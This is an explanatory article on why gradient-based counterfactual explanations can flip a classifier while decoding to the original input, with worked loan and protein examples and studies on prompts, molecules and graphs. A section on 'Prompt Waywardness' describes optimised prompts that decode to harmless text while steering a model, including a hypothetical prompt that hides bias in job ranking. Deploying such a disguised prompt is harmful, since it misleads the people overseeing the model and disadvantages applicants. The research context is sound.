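# Why gradient-based counterfactual explanations can decode back to the original input

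## Counterfactual explanations and how gradients find them

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for a classifier to change its prediction. In *Protein Counterfactuals via Diffusion-Guided Latent Optimization*, Kłos, Bender and Kades (2026) searched for such explanations by following the gradients of protein classifiers. The prediction flipped every time, but when they converted the results back into protein sequences, each was the sequence the search had started from.

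A protein engineer can't use this result, because the protein proposed as stable is identical to the unstable original. The method that produced it is standard, though, and is easier to follow on a loan application than on a protein.

The predictor f is the classifier whose decision is to be explained. It takes an input x, a list of numbers, and computes a single score called the logit. The logit can be any number, and a fixed formula converts it into a probability: a logit of 0 means 50%, 2.9 means about 95%, and −2.9 means about 5%. In a yes-or-no task, the decision changes when the logit crosses zero. The gradient of the logit lists, for each number in the input, the rate at which the logit rises as that number rises and the others stay fixed. A counterfactual search uses this gradient to change the input while keeping the network's weights fixed, unlike training, which uses gradients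 to change the weights.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought this kind of explanation into machine learning. In its example of a loan decision, a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000, and the applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant does not need to know how the bank's software works to understand the decision, contest it or do better next time. In a credit-scoring case in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union similarly held that it may be appropriate to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

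### The objective

A good counterfactual has to reach the desired prediction, and it has to stay close to the original, since an applicant learns little from hearing that a millionaire would have got the loan. Wachter and colleagues put both demands into one quantity and look for the changed input x′ that makes it as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the target score, so the squared term is a classification loss that measures how far the prediction is from the target. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the original and the changed input, and λ sets how much the loss counts relative to that distance. Wachter and colleagues solve for x′ repeatedly, raising λ until the prediction is close enough to the target.

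Later papers often attach the weight to the distance instead. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give the objective in that form, with ℓ standing for any suitable loss:

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ · d(x, x′)

For a fixed weight, the two versions describe the same trade-off, but a large λ in one corresponds to a small λ in the other. Artelt and colleagues call gradient-based methods for minimising this objective "extremely popular" when the predictor is differentiable and so has a gradient to follow, as neural networks do. Decision trees have no such gradient, so people tend to use evolutionary search for them.

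### One gradient step on a loan application

Suppose a bank's predictor uses two features. One is income, in units of £10,000. The other is the applicant's number of pets, a feature borrowed from a loan example by Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. The logit is

f = income + 0.75 × pets − 5.25

and the bank lends when the logit is zero or higher. No sensible lender wants pets in that formula; suppose that the weight of 0.75 got there through some accident of the training data. An applicant with £30,000 and one pet has a logit of 3 + 0.75 − 5.25 = −1.5, or a probability of about 18%, and the bank refuses.

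With a target score of 1 and a search that starts at the applicant's own data, the initial loss is (−1.5 − 1)² = 6.25. Its gradient is 2 × (−2.5) × 1 = −5 for income and 2 × (−2.5) × 0.75 = −3.75 for pets. Both are negative, so raising either feature lowers the loss. If d is the squared distance, its gradient is zero here because x′ still equals x, so the predictor alone determines the direction of the first step.

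Gradient descent subtracts from each feature its gradient entry multiplied by a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, income rises by 0.5, to £35,000, and pets rise by 0.375, to 1.375, which brings the logit to about −0.72. From the next step on, the distance term pulls both features slightly back toward their original values. With λ at 0.1, two more steps bring the logit to about 0.15, turning the refusal into an approval at an income of roughly £40,600 and 1.8 pets.

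The search can return impossible values, such as 1.8 pets. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with data on law students, where race could only be 0 or 1 but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the answer closer to the original input.

The number of pets also changed because the gradient reflects whatever the predictor responds to, whether or not it should matter. This can help an auditor discover that pets count towards a loan, but it can also help an applicant cheat. In Freiesleben's version, the applicant declares two more pets on the form. With the formula above, that raises the logit from −1.5 to 0, and the loan is approved even though the applicant's finances haven't changed.

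The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance d. In the units used so far, the nearest point at which the bank would lend is £9,600 more income and 0.72 more pets. If we record income in thousands of pounds instead, without changing the predictor's decisions, the nearest such point becomes £262 more income and almost two more pets. The same change in income now adds more to the distance, so the nearest point relies more on pets. Wachter and colleagues encountered a similar problem, and they recommend dividing each feature's change by that feature's typical spread in the data and then adding up the absolute values. This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to read.

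### The same objective produces adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for a small change r to the pixels that minimised

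c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. Write x′ for x + r and this is a distance penalty plus a classification loss, with the weight on the distance. It is the counterfactual objective, four years before the paper on loans. For every network they studied and every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found an altered copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye and that the network misclassified. In one set of examples the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

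Freiesleben, too, writes the searches for adversarial examples and counterfactuals as one optimisation problem, though whether their results are the same kind of thing is disputed. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) also uses a single formula for both, and the choice of d influences which one the search produces.

Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem. Their paper discusses a well-known method for fooling image classifiers, which finds the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and calls the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They observe that such altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They therefore warn that describing a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as describing a nearby one, and later work has supported this. They add that nobody can rely on counterfactuals to explain decisions about data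 such as natural images until researchers can characterise that data better.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, make the same distinction. They say the penalty approach generally works for tables of data but is prone to return invisible changes for images. A loan form has a few entries, each with a meaning, so people can understand even a silly counterfactual about pets. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 200,000 entries, each of which means almost nothing on its own. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, give an example using a photograph of a face that a classifier labels "not blond". Following the gradient in the pixels produces a picture that the classifier labels blond with high confidence, but the hair has not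 changed, and the difference between the two pictures resembles unstructured noise.

### Realistic inputs and the data manifold

An image made of 200,000 random pixel values looks like static and practically never like a face. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible images. Researchers usually assume that this part, called the data manifold, is thin and has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. Dombrowski and colleagues define a counterfactual as a changed input that stays on the manifold, and they measure its distance from the original along the manifold instead of straight through the surrounding space. A digit rotated by a few degrees is very close to the original by this measure, even though a great many of its pixels differ.

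The manifold is a working assumption. Kłos and colleagues say they know of no proof of it for images or proteins, and that the evidence also fits disconnected clusters. They think the assumption is less certain for proteins, because a single mutation can stop a protein from folding. Whether or not the manifold exists, the objective contains no term for realism. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) notes that plain gradient descent does not account for the manifold's geometry, so its result is not guaranteed to lie on the manifold.

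Many attempts to add the missing realism use a generative model, a network trained to produce new data resembling its training data. A diffusion model is a generative model that removes noise step by step. It learns to do this by reversing a process that gradually turns data into noise, as Lai, Song and colleagues explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). It produces new samples from pure noise, and can also turn a lightly noised input into a realistic sample close to that input.

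### Why text and proteins need embeddings

A gradient step can change a pixel slightly, but it can't do the same to a protein or a sentence. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each one of twenty types, and a sentence is a chain of words. Nothing lies a tenth of the way from one amino acid to another, so a small step doesn't produce another valid sequence. Wachter and colleagues tried each value of their two-valued variable in turn, but that doesn't scale to long chains. The fluorescent proteins in the study by Kłos and colleagues average 237 amino acids, and a chain of that length has about 10³⁰⁸ possible sequences.

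The usual solution is to search a continuous space. An encoder E turns an input x into a list of numbers z = E(x), called its embedding or latent vector. A decoder D turns an embedding back into an input. Each entry of z can change by any amount, so gradient descent works on z just as it did on income.

In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, Pope and Fern (2021) give this reason for not optimising the words directly. They minimise a classification loss plus a distance penalty over the word embeddings, then use a language model to propose actual words. For proteins, Kłos and colleagues use an existing encoder and decoder. The encoder compresses the internal activity of a network that predicts protein structure into an embedding, and the decoder recovers the amino acids from that embedding. Encoding a protein and immediately decoding it returns more than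 99% of its amino acids correctly.

When a model uses an encoder and decoder, "the input" can mean either the sequence or its embedding. The predictor of Kłos and colleagues takes the embedding z as its input and never receives the decoded sequence. A gradient search on that predictor changes z until f(z) crosses the threshold. Because people can't interpret the several thousand numbers in z, the person who asked for an explanation receives the decoded sequence D(z) and looks there for the change that flipped the prediction.

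A search is unconstrained if nothing forces its result to be realistic or to differ from the original once decoded. The plain gradient search in the protein study was unconstrained because it minimised only a classification loss over z, without even a distance penalty.

Adding the distance penalty would not have required the result to be plausible or to differ from the original. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, point out that an adversarial image often satisfies the whole objective, because the prediction has changed and the distance is small. Such an image is not plausible, but the objective does not measure plausibility. The penalty is zero when z has not moved and grows as z moves away, so it can only keep the search closer to its starting point.

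A simple rule can force the decoded text to differ from the original. When Pope and Fern translate their optimised embeddings back into words, they remove the original word from the candidates for each position. They then run the classifier on the rewritten text and accept it as a counterfactual only if the prediction changes.

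## Experiments in which optimised vectors decoded to the original

Kłos and colleagues ran the plain gradient search only as a baseline for their own method, and they discuss its failure in a few lines. At least one of the search's settings may have pushed the result towards 100%.

### The protein baseline

Kłos and colleagues used the encoder and decoder from a system called CHEAP without changing them. A CHEAP embedding has one row of numbers for each position in the protein. The decoder works on one row at a time, so the amino acid at position 40 depends on row 40 alone. The predictor joins all the rows into one long list and passes it through a small network, with layers of 512 and 256 units, that outputs a single logit. Small changes in many rows can therefore add up in the predictor while no single row changes enough to decode to a different amino acid.

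There were three tasks, each with its own predictor. The fluorescence task was to turn a dark variant of green fluorescent protein into a bright one. The stability task was to turn an unstable protein into a stable one, using much shorter proteins that averaged 45 amino acids. The third task was to turn an inactive variant of part of an enzyme called Ube4b into an active one. For stability and enzyme activity, Kłos and colleagues dropped the middle third of the measurements to separate the two classes clearly. They also left out every test protein that the predictor misclassified, so each search began from a correct prediction.

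The search starts at the protein's embedding and takes 50 gradient steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01. It keeps whichever embedding gives the highest confidence in the target class. If that confidence is at least 0.95, the search counts as a success, regardless of what the embedding decodes to.

A second measure, the adversarial rate, is the share of successful counterfactuals that decode to the original sequence. The table shows both measures for the gradient search, averaged over three runs, and the success rates of two baselines that mutate the sequence directly.

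| Task | Test proteins | Gradient search, success rate | Gradient search, adversarial rate | Genetic algorithm, success rate | Random mutation, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescence | 2,209 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Stability | 2,093 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Enzyme activity | 2,600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The gradient search has a much higher success rate than the other two baselines, but it produces no new proteins.

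The genetic algorithm and the random mutations have an adversarial rate of zero by construction. Both change the sequence before encoding it for the predictor, so every flip comes with at least one mutation. A rate of zero does not rule out that a mutated protein scores high because of a quirk of the predictor, since the adversarial rate counts only flips that leave the sequence unchanged.

If CHEAP recovered exactly 99% of amino acids, with independent errors, it would reproduce only about one in eleven proteins of length 237 without a mistake. Every fluorescence result matched its original, so either CHEAP is far more accurate than that on these proteins, or the results were compared with the decoded version of the original embedding. Kłos and colleagues do not specify which. Either way, the search did not change what the decoder returned.

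### What the experiment measured

Kłos and colleagues write that the result confirms "exploitable high-frequency artifacts" in the predictor, meaning that its output changes rapidly when the embedding moves slightly. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it, because they measured the predictor's confidence and the decoded sequence, not how rapidly the output changes as the embedding moves.

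A predictor with no high-frequency variation could produce the same table. Suppose the embedding has 5,000 entries and the predictor's logit is a weighted sum of them, with weights of magnitude about 0.012. Moving every entry by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the logit increases it by 6, which is enough to go from 5% confidence to 95%. The slope of a weighted sum is the same everywhere, so the change is large only because so many entries contribute to it.

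The closest thing to direct evidence is an ablation in which Kłos and colleagues removed parts of their repaired method one by one. Leaving out the steps that smooth the predictor raised the adversarial rate significantly. This links the problem to how they trained the predictor, though still not to frequency in particular.

A poor predictor doesn't explain the result, because the gradient search had an adversarial rate of 1.00 against both the fluorescence predictor and the less accurate enzyme predictor. Given one bright and one dark protein, the fluorescence predictor scores the bright one higher about 99% of the time. On the equivalent test, the enzyme predictor ranks the pair correctly 82% of the time.

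The step budget may have mattered more than any other setting. Adam rescales each entry's gradient so that the entry moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the gradient's size. Fifty steps of 0.01 can therefore move an entry by about 0.5 in total. Kłos and colleagues do not report how far a row has to move before it decodes to a different amino acid, so it is unclear whether 0.5 is a large move. They also report the baseline only at this setting.

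All the flips happened within the budget, so they are not in doubt. The 100% figure is less certain, because some of the embeddings might have decoded to new sequences with more or larger steps. Those sequences would not necessarily have been better explanations, since a search that continues past the flip can just as well end at a protein that doesn't fold.

### Prompts that read as unrelated text

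The closest parallel comes from language models. A prompt is text placed before an input to specify the task. Instead of writing one, a developer can start with a list of embeddings, one per word, and adjust them by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed, until the model does the task well. The result is called a continuous prompt, and anyone who wants to know what it means has to convert it back into words.

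Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that an optimised prompt can decode to words that reveal little about what it does. They started from the embedding of a text unrelated to the task, optimised it for the task, and then decoded each vector to the word whose embedding matched it best. One starting text was a line of computer code that keeps a number within a range. After optimisation, the prompt still decoded to that code, word for word. Yet with this prompt, the language model GPT-2 sorted film reviews into five grades with 50.5% accuracy, about as well as with prompts optimised without any restriction on what they decoded to.

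They repeated this with 62 starting texts on five classification tasks. On four of the tasks, the decoded prompts overlapped with their starting texts by at least 94% on average, which usually means at most one wrong word. Accuracy on those tasks fell by no more than 2% relative to unrestricted prompts. On the fifth task, classifying questions, the overlap was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%.

Khashabi and colleagues also optimised prompts that decoded to a correct description of the task. These lost about 1.5% of accuracy, the same as prompts that decoded to irrelevant text, so the decoded words were no more informative when they were correct. They point out that a company could exploit this by selling a prompt for ranking job applications that decodes to a harmless instruction but disadvantages a minority group.

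Khashabi and colleagues added a distance penalty to keep each prompt near its starting text. Without the penalty, the optimised prompts decoded to seemingly irrelevant words, whereas the unconstrained search in the protein experiment always decoded to its starting sequence.

The step budget is one possible reason. The prompt searches ran for 2,000 steps and the protein searches for 50, both at a learning rate of 0.01. The results are what one would expect if the protein searches stopped too early, but the two studies also used different models and embeddings, so the comparison is inconclusive.

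The effect grew with model size. Between the GPT-2 versions with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy on one sentiment task shrank from 1.2% to 0.2%. Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and with only four words the overlap fell below 60%. Today's language models are far larger than GPT-2, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the trend gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear.

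### Rounding in molecules and graphs

Any method that turns fractions back into whole symbols can fail in the same way. In *Deep Molecular Dreaming*, Shen, Krenn and colleagues (2020) wrote each molecule as a string of symbols, and each symbol as a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the symbol. They followed a network's gradient to raise or lower logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fatty substances rather than in water.

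The search worked only after they added noise to its starting point by replacing every zero with a random number, up to a limit typically between 0.5 and 0.9. At a limit of 0.9, the average logP of 10,000 small molecules rose from 0.36 to 1.52 when the target was high and fell to −0.29 when it was low. With a much lower limit, the search could not optimise the molecules.

Shen and colleagues attribute the trouble to mixing whole numbers with fractions, which made the search slow to converge. It could also be read as decoding back to the original. If the decoder picks the largest number in each row, a rival symbol that starts at 0.85 needs only a small change to overtake the 1, while one that starts at zero needs a much larger change. However, they do not count how many molecules came back unchanged.

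Graphs, which consist of points and the links between them, raise a similar problem. A table of zeros and ones records which points belong to which links. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) lets these entries take fractional values during the search, then rounds them at a threshold of 0.5. An entry could fall from 1 to 0.6, changing the prediction, and then round back to 1. If every altered entry did this, the explanation would be the original graph. The design allows this, but there seems to be no documented case of it.

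*Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) describes XPlore, a method that rounds the graph before prediction instead of after. Rounding has no useful gradient, so XPlore computes the gradient as if the rounding step were not there. Since the predictor only receives rounded graphs, a graph identical to the original gets the original prediction and can't count as a success.

### Forcing the text to change

Researchers have long known that optimised text embeddings are hard to convert back into words. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, observed that a word's embedding typically no longer matches any word in the dictionary after a gradient step. They therefore moved each embedding only towards one nearby word, and altered only the words with the largest shifts.

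CLOSS, the method of Pope and Fern, lets the embeddings move more freely and instead restricts the decoding by banning the original words. Their results therefore don't show how often the optimised embeddings would have decoded to those words.

Pope and Fern tested how much the gradient search contributes by removing it and having a language model suggest substitutes from the original text instead. They kept the rest of the method, which looks for a combination of substitutes that flips the prediction. Without the gradient search, the share of failed attempts on short film reviews rose from 4.2% to 7.3% with one classifier and from 4.1% to 8.4% with another. On a question-answering task the increases were smaller, from 5.1% to 7.2% and from 3.5% to 6.1%.

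The gradient search helps, but more than nine in ten attempts succeeded without it. The texts also read more naturally without it, as judged by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For one classifier, removing the search lowered perplexity on the film reviews from 72.4 to 63.3. Pope and Fern suggest that optimisation can produce embeddings unlike those of any text the language model has processed, and they recommend leaving it out where natural wording is critical. Most of the method's success seems to come from trying real words and checking the prediction each time.

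### Two networks, one embedding

The protein search changed the predictor's output but not the decoder's. In *What if This Modified That?* (2021), Tucker, Qian and Levy found a similar split inside language models. They used probes, small networks trained to recover some property of a sentence, in this case its grammatical structure, from a language model's embeddings.

In the sentence "A girl saw a boy with a telescope", either of them could have the telescope, depending on how the words are grouped. Tucker and colleagues used gradient descent to change the sentence's embedding until a probe's output matched one of the two groupings. They then passed the result through the remaining layers of a question-answering model and checked its answer about who had the telescope. The probe's output changed as intended, but the model's answer hardly depended on the chosen grouping. A related model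 that fills in missing words did respond as expected, though only with some types of probe.

They took this as a sign, though not proof, that the question-answering model didn't use the grammar the probes had found. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues revised that conclusion in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022). They found that the embeddings held the same grammatical information more than once, and that either half of an embedding contained nearly as much of it as the whole. A probe could therefore rely on one copy while the model relied on another, and following the probe's gradient would then alter a copy the model didn't use.

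To get around this, Tucker and colleagues trained new probes while randomly switching off parts of their input, so that the probes would rely on every copy. With these probes, the question-answering model did respond, and setting the embedding to the correct grammatical structure improved its answers on a set of difficult questions. Two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another still barely responded, with shifts of at most 1%.

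The follow-up gives reason to be cautious about the protein result. An unchanged sequence shows that the search altered nothing the decoder depends on, but the predictor might still have learned something about fluorescence or stability. It might rely on numbers that carry this information but that the decoder doesn't need to name the amino acids. Kłos and colleagues did not test for this.

### Edits that score well by doing little

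An edit that leaves most of a text unchanged can also score well without any gradient search. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) compared ways of changing the gender of the person in a short biography by editing the embedding of the whole text and decoding the result. The two comparison methods were linear maps, fixed formulas calculated from the average and spread of the embeddings for each gender. They use neither gradients nor a classifier, so they are not adversarial counterfactuals, but their scores are relevant here.

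BLEU measures the word overlap between each decoded text and a reference in which only the gendered words have changed. The simpler linear map, which shifts every embedding by the difference between the two averages, scored 61 out of 100, against 33 for Saillenfest's method. But only 46% of the gendered words in the simpler map's output matched the intended gender, compared with 85% for Saillenfest's method. The other linear map reached 65%, with results such as "He received her BA in Mathematics Education".

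The linear maps got about half or more of the gendered words right, so Saillenfest overstates the case in concluding that they act as "near-identity functions" and get their overlap by reconstructing the original. Some of the new method's low overlap also comes from errors. In the same biography, it moved a college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and invented a university. When Saillenfest decoded the embeddings of correctly rewritten biographies, the overlap was 79, and 98% of the gendered words were right, so a good edit can do well on both measures.

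## Why a decoder can return the original after the prediction has flipped

The decoder in the protein study has 21 options at each position: the twenty amino acids and a placeholder for an unknown one. It scores each option and outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose leucine scores 9 at some position and the runner-up, isoleucine, scores 4. A small change to the embedding might bring the scores to 8.5 and 4.6, and the decoder would still output leucine. The predictor's logit, however, depends directly on the numbers in the embedding, so it shifts a little whenever they do.

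A prediction can therefore flip while the decoded sequence stays the same. Whether this happens depends on how far the embedding must move to flip the prediction and how far it can move before any amino acid changes.

### Decoding regions

The decoding region of an input is the set of all embeddings that the decoder turns into that input. The predictor's output can vary within this region even though the decoded sequence stays the same.

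Some decoders pick the word whose embedding is nearest, which divides the space into one cell per word (a Voronoi diagram). Khashabi and colleagues prove that infinitely many embeddings decode to each text under any such decoder that uses a proper distance, and under all but a negligible share of other decoders. A search can exploit the region that decodes to a text only if the predictor's output also varies enough within it. They argue that deep networks vary enough because the embedding enters before the first layer and every later layer can build on small differences in it.

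The shape of a region is easiest to work out when each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. The region is then a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, and on each side another option has the same score as the current winner. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which presents a method for finding very small adversarial changes, describes the same geometry for image classifiers that pick the highest of several such scores.

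Moving parallel to all of these sides never changes the winner. With 21 options, the winner has 20 rivals, and its lead over each depends on movement in only one direction. A row of 1,024 numbers, the size used in the protein study, can therefore move any distance in at least 1,004 independent directions without changing the amino acid. If the predictor responds to any of those directions, a search can use them to raise the logit.

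The real decoder is a two-layer network, which Lu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained in *Tokenized and continuous embedding compressions of protein sequence and structure*, the paper that introduced the CHEAP embeddings. The decoder's regions can have curved sides, so the figure of 1,004 does not apply to it. But their compression experiments also suggest that identifying an amino acid takes only a small part of the information a row can hold. After compressing each row from 1,024 numbers to 8, they could still recover nearly all the amino acids.

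### The distance condition

Let z₀ be the embedding of the original input. A small step away from z₀ changes the logit by roughly the sum of each number's change multiplied by its entry in the gradient. For a step of a given length, this sum is largest when the step points along the gradient, and it then equals the length of the step times the length of the gradient. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.) The shortest step that brings the logit to zero therefore has a length of about

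|f(z₀)| / ‖∇f(z₀)‖

where ∇f is the gradient and the double bars denote its length. The formula is exact when the logit is a weighted sum. The loan applicant from the earlier example has a logit of −1.5 and a gradient of 1 for income and 0.75 for pets. The gradient's length is 1.25, so the distance is 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2. That matches the nearest approval found earlier, which needed 0.96 more units of income (£9,600) and 0.72 more pets.

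For other predictors, the gradient changes as the input changes, so the formula is only a first approximation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the step it gives, recompute the gradient, and repeat until the predicted class changes.

Now let r be the radius of the largest ball around z₀ that fits inside the decoding region. Every embedding closer to z₀ than r decodes to the original. So if

|f(z₀)| / ‖∇f(z₀)‖ < r

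then, as far as the approximation holds, the nearest embedding with a flipped prediction decodes to the original. A search that aims for 95% confidence has to reach a logit of 2.944 instead of zero, which means replacing |f(z₀)| with 2.944 − f(z₀).

When this condition holds, a stronger distance penalty cannot help, because everything closer to z₀ also decodes to the original. If the penalty is too strong, the prediction also stops flipping. Khashabi and colleagues found a similar pattern on two classification tasks. As they raised the weight of their distance penalty from 0 to 0.03, the optimised prompts decoded to text closer to their starting texts, and accuracy fell slightly.

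The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If a decoder works on one position at a time, the decoded sequence stays the same as long as no row moves too far. A step spread over many rows can therefore be much longer than r and still decode to the original.

### An invented example with 1,000 numbers

In this invented example, a protein has 20 positions, with 50 numbers per position. The predictor's logit is a weighted sum of all 1,000 numbers plus a constant, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. The original protein has a logit of −3, which is a probability of about 5%. The search's target logit is 2.944, so the logit has to rise by 5.944. An amino acid in this example can change only if its row of 50 numbers moves by at least 1.5.

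The shortest step moves all 1,000 numbers by the same amount, each in whichever direction raises the logit. Moving every number by 1 would raise the logit by 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, so each number needs to move by only 5.944 / 50 = 0.119. A row contains 50 numbers, so it moves a distance of 0.119 × √50 = 0.84. This is below 1.5 in every row, so all 20 amino acids stay the same even though the predictor now gives 95% confidence.

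The whole step is 3.76 long. The largest ball inside the decoding region may have a radius of only 1.5, because a step of that length in a single row could change an amino acid. The ball condition can therefore fail in this example even though the decoder returns the original sequence.

If the search can change only 5 of the 20 positions, the same rise in the logit has to come from 250 numbers. Each number then moves by 0.476 and each of the five rows moves by 3.36, which is more than twice the minimum needed for a new amino acid. Kłos and colleagues similarly limit their method to five positions.

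A movement of 3.36 changes an amino acid only if it is in the right direction. The figure of 1.5 is for a move straight towards the closest rival, and the predictor's gradient may point somewhere else. In 50 dimensions, two random directions are usually close to a right angle, so a move along one typically covers only about 1/√50, or 14%, of its length along the other. If the gradient were unrelated to the decoder's choices, a row that moved by 3.36 would typically get only about 0.5 closer to any particular rival.

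### Why the number of dimensions matters

In the invented example, the movement per row shrinks as the protein gets longer. With 11 positions, spreading the change evenly would move each row by 1.53, just enough for an amino acid to change. Each row would move by 1.40 with 12 positions and by 0.17 with 100. These figures assume the weights stay at 0.05. To cancel the effect entirely, the weights would have to be inversely proportional to the number of positions.

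Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, measured how such changes spread in a language model with 3 billion parameters. They moved the embeddings of the input text one gradient step in the direction that raised the model's error, then decoded each embedding to the most similar token (a word or part of a word). No tokens changed on any of the six tasks.

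The total movement was similar for short and long texts, averaging 0.047 for tweets in one task and 0.051 for news articles in another. The average movement per token was 0.0075 for the tweets but 0.0013 for the articles, about a sixth as much. One would expect this if longer inputs spread the same change over more positions.

Liu and colleagues did not report how many predictions flipped in that test, so it shows that the text stayed the same but not whether the model's answer changed. In another test, attacks on the input embeddings cut a fine-tuned model's average score across the six tasks from 53 to 32, so changes of this kind can affect the output.

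Images show a similar trend, with larger images needing smaller relative changes to flip the prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the smallest change they could find that altered a classifier's decision, as a share of the image's length as a vector of pixel values. It averaged 11% and 20% for two networks that classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and 0.2% and 0.3% for two networks that classify much larger colour photographs. The networks and tasks also differed, so image size may explain only part of the gap.

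The number of dimensions also affects the decoding regions. In *Self-conditioned Embedding Diffusion for Text Generation*, Strudel, Tallec and colleagues (2022) gradually added noise to the word embeddings of a sentence about a quick brown fox and looked up the nearest word at each stage. With 896 numbers per word, the nearest word was usually still the original until there was so much noise that almost any word could be nearest. With 32 numbers per word, related words appeared along the way, with "brown" becoming "grey" and "quick" becoming "swift". Strudel and colleagues suggest that a vocabulary of 32,000 words leaves a 896-dimensional space mostly empty.

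*Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) likewise notes that a little random noise is unlikely to change a word embedding's nearest neighbour. But a gradient step is not random, and if a predictor has learned which amino acids matter, its gradient may point partly towards one of them. The decoded sequence would then change sooner than the noise experiments suggest.

Regions also tend to be smaller when there are more tokens. *CANDI* (2025) drew vocabularies of different sizes at random from GPT-2's word embeddings and found that small amounts of noise changed the decoded word more easily when the vocabulary was larger. The regions for twenty amino acids might therefore be larger than those for tens of thousands of words, although protein embeddings come from a different kind of network and may be arranged differently.

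The region that decodes to each word can be small even in a high-dimensional embedding space. *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* (2026) reports that when a diffusion model and its word embeddings are trained together, the embeddings can collapse until the decoder cannot tell them apart. Even a small amount of noise then changes the decoded word. The result of a gradient search in such a space would seldom decode to the original input, but the new words could easily be meaningless.

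### What the predictor takes as its input

When the predictor takes the embedding as its input, as in the protein study, the decoder can return exactly the original sequence after the prediction has flipped, because nothing requires the decoded sequence to change when the prediction does.

When an image classifier takes pixels as input, there is no decoder, and the search changes the picture itself. If the prediction has flipped, the picture must differ from the original. The difference may still be invisible, as in the photograph from Dombrowski and colleagues that a classifier labelled "blond" without any visible change to the hair. The exact original could come back only in a later step, such as saving the picture. Common image formats store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so saving would round away any change smaller than half a level. If every change were that small, the saved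 picture would be identical to the original and get the original prediction.

In a third arrangement, the search changes an embedding z, but the predictor receives the decoded input D(z). Dombrowski and colleagues use this arrangement with a generative model as the decoder. As with the rounded graphs in XPlore, the decoder cannot return the exact original after a flip, because the predictor always gives the original input its original prediction. The decoded input can still differ negligibly from the original, for example by faint noise in an image or a single irrelevant mutation that happens to trigger a quirk of the predictor.

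This arrangement is harder to use for proteins and text. D(z) is constant throughout a decoding region, so the prediction is constant there too. Its gradient is therefore zero and gives the search no direction. Pope and Fern avoid the problem by optimising the embeddings first and running the classifier on actual words afterwards.

### Encoding the result again

A similar check is available after a search on embeddings: decode the result, encode it again and run the predictor on the new embedding. Write x₀ for the original input and z* for the result of the search. If D(z*) = x₀, then

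E(D(z*)) = E(x₀) = z₀

and therefore

f(E(D(z*))) = f(z₀)

If the decoder returns the original protein, encoding that protein again gives z₀, its only embedding, and the original prediction returns. The prediction had flipped only at z*, which is a different embedding. If the results in the protein study decoded to exactly the original sequences, re-encoding them and checking the predictions would reduce the gradient search's success rate from 100% to zero.

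If the decoder's output after the flip matched only a slightly wrong decoding of the original embedding, encoding that output again would give an embedding that is probably close to z₀ but not identical to it. The original prediction would then probably return.

Re-encoding can also undo a flip when the decoded sequence did change. The encoder computes each row from the whole protein, so changing one amino acid also affects the other rows. The search may not have changed those rows in the same way, so the mutated protein's embedding can differ from z*, and the predictor may no longer give the target class.

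Running the encoder is slow. Kłos and colleagues found that encoding took 97% of the computing time for random mutation and 94% for the genetic algorithm, the two baselines that mutate sequences directly and so have to encode every candidate. Checking only the final result of a gradient search would need one extra pass through the encoder.

### Estimates for the protein predictors

Kłos and colleagues report the average length of the gradient for each of their original predictors, which is enough to roughly estimate how far a search moves. The table gives these estimates, calculated from the measured gradient lengths, assuming that each search starts at a logit of −3 and aims for 2.944, that the gradient stays constant, and that the movement is spread evenly over proteins of average length.

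| Task | Average gradient length | Estimated total movement | Per position | Per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescence | 2.21 | 2.7 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Stability | 1.38 | 4.3 | 0.64 | 0.020 |
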